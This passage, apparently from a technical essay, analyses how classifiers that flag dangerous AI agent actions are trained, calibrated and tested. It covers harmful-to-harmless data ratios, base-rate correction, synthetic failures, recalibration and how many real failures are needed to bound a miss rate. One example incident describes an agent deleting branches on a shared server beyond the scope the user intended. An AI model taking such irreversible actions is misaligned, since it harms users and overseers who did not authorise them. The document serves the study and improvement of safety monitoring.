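Huang and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful to harmless plans in AuraGen's training data. Raising it from 1:3 to 4:1 increased the share of harmful plans caught by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans at a fixed ratio often added only 2 to 5 points. The team settled on 4:1. Gains from raising the ratio levelled off between 4:1 and 6:1, and some measures declined slightly beyond that.

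The comparison suggests that the ratio matters, not just the number of harmful examples. Going from a quarter harmful to four-fifths harmful multiplies that number by 3.2, while the fivefold larger training set multiplies it by five and achieved much less. But a classifier trained mostly on harmful plans is also more likely to flag any plan, much as if someone had lowered its threshold. Without an AUROC for each ratio, it is hard to tell how much of the gain would have come from lowering the threshold alone. The test set was also 40% harmful, so flagging more plans helps far more there than it would in ordinary use.

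The team's experiment with hard examples raises the same question. After the first round of training, they ran the classifier on its own training data and called the plans it got wrong "hard" and the rest "easy". A second round, using reinforcement learning, was unstable when it used only hard plans. Adding easy plans helped a great deal, but the benefit shrank as the number of easy plans rose from one to three per hard plan. The instability is a reason not to train on a handful of difficult real failures alone. Some hard examples are hard because their labels are wrong, and a classifier trained only on hard examples has to fit those errors.

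The second round cut misses from 6.1% to 2.7% but, judging from the reported accuracies, also raised false alarms from about 3% to 7%. But the classifier also got better at naming the kind of risk (from 57% to 65% correct). A lower threshold would not explain that improvement, so the classifier did learn something from the second round.

### Training examples, seeds or test cases

Training directly on real failures gives the classifier details that synthetic data may lack, such as the exact format of the logs and the ordinary ways requests go wrong. But 50 examples cover few kinds of failure, and neither Martin and Roger nor Huang and colleagues tested how much so few examples add.

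Developers can get more training data from a real failure by having a language model write variants of it. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent selected branches on the shared server by a name pattern and tried to delete them. A model could keep the vague request, the irreversible action and the scope wider than the user meant, but move the failure to cloud storage, database tables or calendar entries. It could also write a harmless counterpart for each variant, in which the user names exactly what to delete. The crash generator that starts from a small library of real crashes uses the same idea. The variants are still synthetic, though, and the model may replace a subtle misunderstanding with an obvious one.

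Keeping all the real failures for testing gives the most reliable estimate of the miss rate. If a classifier catches all of 52 failures, its true miss rate is below 5.6% with 95% confidence. If developers train on half of them and the classifier catches the other 26, that upper bound rises to 10.9%. Since 26 examples are unlikely to change a classifier trained on thousands, a collection this small is better used for testing.

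Cross-validation is a compromise between using the real failures for training and saving them for testing. Developers divide the failures into five groups, train a classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has served as the test. All 52 failures then count towards the performance estimate, though the estimate describes five slightly different classifiers. Synthetic variants must stay in the same group as the real failure they were generated from. Otherwise a classifier could train on a variant of an incident it is tested on, and its score would partly reflect memorization.

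As the log of real failures grows, developers can move older ones into the training set and test on the newest. Testing on the newest failures also shows whether the classifier keeps up with changes in the agent.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Like the fear model, a classifier trained on data in which half the examples are dangerous gives scores that are far too high to use as probabilities. If only the proportion of dangerous examples differs between training and use, a simple formula corrects the scores.

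By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript x is dangerous are the product of two ratios:

odds = [p(x | dangerous) / p(x | harmless)] × [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The first ratio is the evidence in the transcript, and the second reflects how common danger is. Let q be the dangerous share of the training set and π the base rate in actual use. An ideal classifier's score s has odds s / (1 − s), which contain q where they should contain π. Dividing out one and multiplying by the other gives

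corrected odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

If half the training examples are dangerous, q / (1 − q) is 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, π / (1 − π) is 1/9,999. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, so the corrected odds are 99/9,999 and the corrected probability is about 1%.

| Score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
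| 0.9999 | 50% |

The correction greatly magnifies small differences near the top of the scale, including errors. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show how much this can matter in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*. They predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training records contained a fire. They discarded most of the records without a fire, trained random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) on the rest, and corrected the predictions with an equivalent formula. The predicted number of fires varied by more than 40% depending on the share of records kept and a technical setting of the forest, although neither should affect the total.

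A simulated example shows one of the causes. Two forests gave nearly the same top scores, 0.984 and 0.952, but after correction these became 65% and 37%. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead, at least for models built from decision trees.

### Why synthetic failures break the formula

The formula assumes that dangerous transcripts look the same in training and in use, and that harmless ones do too. Only their proportions may differ. This holds when developers discard harmless logs at random, but synthetic failures follow p_syn(x | dangerous) instead of p_real(x | dangerous). The corrected odds are then wrong by the factor

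p_syn(x | dangerous) / p_real(x | dangerous)

In the earlier example, a stylistic mark appears in 95% of synthetic failures and 1% of real logs. Suppose the events in a real transcript make danger exactly as likely as not. If the transcript lacks the mark, as 99% of real failures do, the factor is 0.05/0.99 and the formula gives a probability of danger of about 5%. If it has the mark, the factor is 95 and the formula gives 99%. Both results are far from the correct 50%, even though the base rate is right.

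Importance weights can't solve this as they do for searched failures, because nobody knows p_real(x | dangerous) for transcripts well enough to compute them.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found the same limitation with SMOTE, a much simpler way of making synthetic data. SMOTE takes a real case from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, and creates a new case somewhere on the line between them. The base-rate formula does not correct the resulting scores, because the synthetic cases change what the rare class looks like. Transcripts from a language model can be much further from any real failure than SMOTE's cases are, so the formula will probably do worse with them.

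### An uncorrected score as a penalty

When a classifier's score is used as a reward penalty, as in intrinsic fear, the constant λ that multiplies the score can correct for scores that are all too high by the same factor. But in the table above, the score of 0.5 is 5,000 times too high and the score of 0.9999 is only twice too high, so no single λ corrects both.

Suppose λ is 40, the base rate is one in 10,000, and an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The short route passes through one state that scores 0.9999, while the long route passes through three states that score 0.5 each.

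| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from uncorrected scores | 40 | 60 |
| True chance of a catastrophe | 50% | 0.03% |
| Penalty from corrected scores | 20 | 0.012 |

Training on uncorrected scores pushes the agent towards the route that ends in catastrophe half the time. Correcting the scores makes it take the long route and lets λ be read as the penalty for one catastrophe, measured in reward. The distortion matters less if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, as they may be in a simple game.

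This problem affects a blocker less, because the correction never changes the order of the cases. Blocking every action with a score above 0.99 blocks the same actions as a threshold of 1% on the corrected probability. But developers who keep the usual score threshold of 0.5 are in effect blocking at a corrected probability of 0.01%, so they accept up to 9,999 false alarms for each catastrophe prevented. That may be reasonable for an action that could wipe a company's database, but it is hard to justify for one that could delete a temporary file.

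### What rebalancing does in practice

Medical researchers have studied rebalancing closely, because doctors act on predicted risks and most diseases are rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used data on 3,369 ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. It compared models trained on the original data with models trained on data balanced by discarding benign tumours, duplicating malignant ones or applying SMOTE. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but all the balanced models strongly overestimated the risk of malignancy.

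In the simulations with a base rate of 1%, the typical balanced model overstated the odds by a factor of at least 90, close to the 99 that the formula gives. Adjusting the scores on the original, unbalanced data removed this overall error.

Balancing raised the share of malignant tumours found at a threshold of 0.5 from 31% to around 70%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 0.19 had much the same effect. This supports the suspicion that part of AuraGen's gain from more harmful plans is only a change of threshold.

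Later work mostly agrees. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, using several kinds of model, including neural networks. Balancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In the one clear exception, discarding harmless cases raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. That data set had 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements, so plenty remained after the cut. Even there, the predicted probabilities became much less accurate.

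In Liu's five data sets, SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867. This conflicts with the medical results, and it is hard to say why from so few data sets. SMOTE raised the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) only from 0.052 to 0.061, while discarding majority cases raised it to 0.186.

These studies show that balancing the classes has little value in itself. Duplicating or interpolating known cases adds no new kinds of failure, but a simulator or a language model can, so the results don't show that synthetic failures are useless. The medical studies also didn't test base rates below 1%, and none of the four studies used transcripts.

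### Recalibrating on real data

Since the formula fails for synthetic failures, developers have to learn the correction from real cases that they kept out of training. Platt scaling is a simple way to do this. It fits two numbers, a and b, so that

log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s))

Here *a* shifts all the scores up or down, and *b* makes them more or less extreme. In Liu's experiments, this step cut SMOTE's calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, below that of the model trained on the original data. It may not always work so well, since Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage from balancing.

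With few real failures, fitting only a is safer because more flexible methods have more to estimate from the same cases. If 26 failures occurred in a known amount of traffic and nobody overlooked any, they determine the overall level of risk to within a factor of about 1.5.

Recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. After recalibration, the classifier that detects only the stylistic mark would give every transcript a probability close to the base rate. It would be well calibrated but still unable to distinguish dangerous transcripts from harmless ones. Developers therefore need to report error rates or the AUROC on real failures alongside any measure of calibration.

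### How little a small test proves

The range of roughly 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's miss rate is a 95% interval, meaning that it contains all the true miss rates for which nine misses in 52 cases would be unsurprising. If the true rate were 9.4%, the expected number of misses would be 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine would be about two standard deviations above the expected number. If the true rate were 29.7%, the expected number would be 15.4 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so nine would be about two standard deviations below.

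Developers need many failures to show that a classifier's miss rate is low, even when it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is m, it catches n failures in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 5%, this probability drops below 5% at n = 59. The table gives the number of real failures needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a given level.

| Miss rate to rule out | Needed with no misses | Needed with one miss |
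|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Even a good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 2% has a 30% chance of catching all 59 failures. These figures also hold only if the failures are independent. Failures that come from the same session or have the same cause provide less evidence.

Comparing two training mixtures on so few cases is just as difficult. Suppose a new mixture catches some of the nine failures that the old one missed, and misses none that the old one caught. It must catch at least six of the nine for chance to be an unlikely explanation (a two-sided probability of 3%). With five, the probability is 6%. A small real test set can therefore reveal a large improvement, but it is too small for choosing between, say, three and four harmful plans per harmless one.

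Real failures are slow to find, particularly those that a classifier misses. At a base rate of one in 10,000 and a miss rate of 17%, a million actions contain 17 missed failures. A reviewer checking unflagged actions at random would have to read about 59,000 to find one. Checking high-scoring actions more often helps, if the developers record the sampling rates and weight the results to match, but it finds few of the failures that the classifier rates as clearly harmless.

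### How many alarms are real?

With a base rate π, a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

With Anthropic's error rates (17% and 0.4%) and an assumed base rate of one in 10,000, this gives the earlier figure of about 2% of alarms being correct. Catching every failure would raise that only to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0083%, or one false alarm in about 12,000 harmless actions. Showing that a classifier had reached this level would take about 36,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, compared with the 10,000 that Anthropic tested.

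The assumed base rate affects the share of alarms that are correct much more than the uncertainty in the measured error rates does. With the same classifier, 17% of alarms would be correct at a base rate of one in 1,000, and 0.2% at one in 100,000.

Whether a 2% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. The same rate would be much harder to accept if a person had to investigate every alarm.
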